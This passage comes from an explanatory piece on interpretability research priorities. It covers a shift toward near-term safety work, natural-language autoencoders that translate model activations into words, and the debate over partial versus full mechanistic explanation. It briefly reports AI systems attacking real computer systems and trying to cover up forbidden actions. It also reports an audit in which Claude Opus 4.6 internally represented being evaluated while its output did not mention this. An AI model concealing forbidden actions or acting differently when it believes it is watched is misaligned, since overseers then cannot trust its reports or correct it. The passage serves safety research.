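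On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proved difficult, and partial answers are needed more urgently. Newer models can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

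*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool suited to these goals, which translates activations into ordinary language. The researchers train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. In Olah's terms, the tool reads the program's memory at one moment, but not its instructions. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey considers such tools too unreliable to be the main line of defence.

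Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, because nobody programmed the mechanisms in either case. Biologists can explain a disease without describing every molecule in the body, and a partial explanation of a network could be similarly useful.

Some researchers still think a full explanation is worth pursuing. Cammarata has become more optimistic because the main obstacle may have been a misreading of the evidence. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that focusing on predictable benefits steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, more practically, that without an account of what the parameters do, engineers will find it hard to make precise changes to a model or to predict how its algorithm will behave on inputs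 unlike those they studied.
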